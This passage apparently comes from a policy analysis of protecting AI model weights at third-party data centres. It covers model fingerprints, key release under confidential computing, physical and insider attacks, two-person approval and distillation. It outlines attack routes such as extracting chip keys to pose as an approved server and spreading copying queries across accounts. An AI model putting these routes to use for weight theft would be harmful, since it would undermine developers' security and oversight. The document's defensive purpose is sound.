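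Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted answer to each question one time in 1,000. If the investigator asks ten questions and gets three planted answers, the probability of a coincidence is about 120 × 0.001^3, or one in 8 million. The fingerprint can therefore still identify the model after later training has removed most of it. The calculation assumes that a coincidence on one question doesn't make a coincidence on another more likely, so the questions should have nothing in common.

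An investigator who has the file can compare the weights directly, using features that don't depend on the order of the units in a layer, such as the sizes of their connections. Heavy retraining or merging with another model weakens the match.

The developer could give each cloud provider a copy with different secret questions, so that a match would show which provider's copy had leaked. Each version would have its own hash, which the key service would need to record. Fingerprints, like watermarks, do not help while a thief runs the model privately.

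### When the custodian controls the building

The main weakness of key release is that the provider in Johor keeps the chips in its own building. Confidential computing mainly protects against someone who controls the machine's software. An industry consortium quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes the goal as making such an attack not "economically or logically viable", which is much weaker than making it impossible. Someone with physical possession of the machine, laboratory equipment and plenty of time may be able to get around this protection.

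Chip vendors have generally responded to research on such physical attacks by saying that their products don't promise to prevent them, and that data-centre operators should control who can touch the machines. This is a reasonable answer when the threat is a burglar, but it doesn't help a developer that is worried about the operator. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks requiring deep physical access among the risks the company's service does not fully eliminate.

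Sources disagree about how exposed the weights are inside current Nvidia chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its main memory and its fast links to other chips unprotected, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes the weights as protected throughout, including in the chip's memory. But *CloakLM* (2026) says that even on Blackwell the weights are unencrypted in memory and only access controls protect them. Access controls should stop a remote hacker, but encryption could matter a great deal against someone with physical access to the chip. The Johor chips are H100s, so their memory is unencrypted on either account.

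Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell also relies on the server's main processor for some of its protection, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the AI chip.

Physical attacks are also more worrying for weights than for location checks, because a thief has to defeat only one server to get the weights, while a smuggler hiding 500 missing chips has to extract a key from each of them. With one chip's secret key and one from the main processor, the thief might be able to imitate an approved server and request the key to the weights. The developer's log would then show an ordinary key release to an approved machine.

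Hardware with stronger tamper protection would help. The SL5 draft calls for such protection wherever weights exist unencrypted, which could include erasing the weights when someone opens the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop. Until then, a developer has to rely on cameras, guards, surprise inspections and its choice of provider. It might keep its most capable model in buildings it controls and let the Johor provider run an older one. Officials who think theft of a particular model would be intolerable should not accept attestation alone as a reason to send it to a custodian they distrust.

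### Insiders

Key release does not protect a copy that the developer's staff can already read. Weights normally exist unencrypted before the developer prepares them for a cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy afterwards, or training the model inside a trusted execution environment from the start. The second option would protect the weights even from the developer's engineers, but it would make their research harder.

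A more practical step is to require two people to approve any dangerous action, such as releasing a key to a new site or adding a program to the approved list. Suppose 50 engineers can each do this alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 5%. If two have to act together and their decisions are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%, since there are 1,225 possible pairs and a one-in-a-million chance that both members of a given pair would try. The actual benefit is smaller because thieves recruit, deceive and threaten colleagues.

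The SL5 draft adds stricter background checks for people with more access, monitoring of staff and a rule that nobody works alone near the most sensitive machines. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. NIST's draft notes that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also be insiders. A developer should therefore list both the people and the agents that can read its weights, and an agent should not be able to give the second approval for its own request.

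### Imitation through ordinary queries

No custody rule covers distillation, because a competitor can train on a model's answers without access to its weights. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, which would take less than an hour to leave the data centre at 10 megabits per second. The chips would pass attestation and every answer would match its replay, because the server would be running as its developer intended.

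Guo and Tomlinson say that data centres hosting a model must try to detect and limit such copying. They could look for accounts that send huge numbers of automated questions, or for many accounts that behave alike. A patient competitor can spread its questions over hundreds of customer accounts and several cloud providers. If the provider can't read its customers' prompts, it can use only their number, size and timing to detect copying.

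### What companies have disclosed

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for the weights of its most capable model at the time, including limits on outgoing data. In June it said it was researching and building confidential inference, and gave securing its weights as one of two main reasons. Its paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and risks, but does not show that every cloud provider running Anthropic's models follows the principles.

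That gap has led critics to argue that the cloud companies probably don't meet Anthropic's own security standard, and that a determined provider could reach the weights. Others reply that the weights run in a locked-down environment that receives keys only when it needs them. Both arguments rest largely on inference. An auditor could test the second argument by examining the key service's rules and requesting a key for an unapproved machine.

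Cohere's service gives outsiders more to check. Its customers can verify the signed statements themselves, and the connection should fail if someone has replaced the expected software. This mainly proves to customers that their own data is safe, but a government would want the same kind of evidence about the weights.

Of the cloud companies' promises that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, Amazon's is the clearest. Its Nitro System is supposed to prevent Amazon's own operators from reaching a customer's data, and its service terms guarantee this. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed Amazon's claims in 2023. The review is useful evidence about the system's design, but it cannot show what happens in each data center years later. Microsoft and Google were offering H100s in confidential mode by September 2025, but the mode protects only customers who choose it.

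Outside researchers have also studied the underlying hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) used intercepted messages between parts of Nvidia's system to work out how it starts up, creates keys and proves its identity. Such work can find design flaws that a vendor has missed.

The SL5 draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but says that listing them does not imply their endorsement. Their participation shows interest in the standard but does not commit either company to meeting it. A firm commitment would name the models and sites it covers, the security level the company claims for each, and the auditor who may test those claims.
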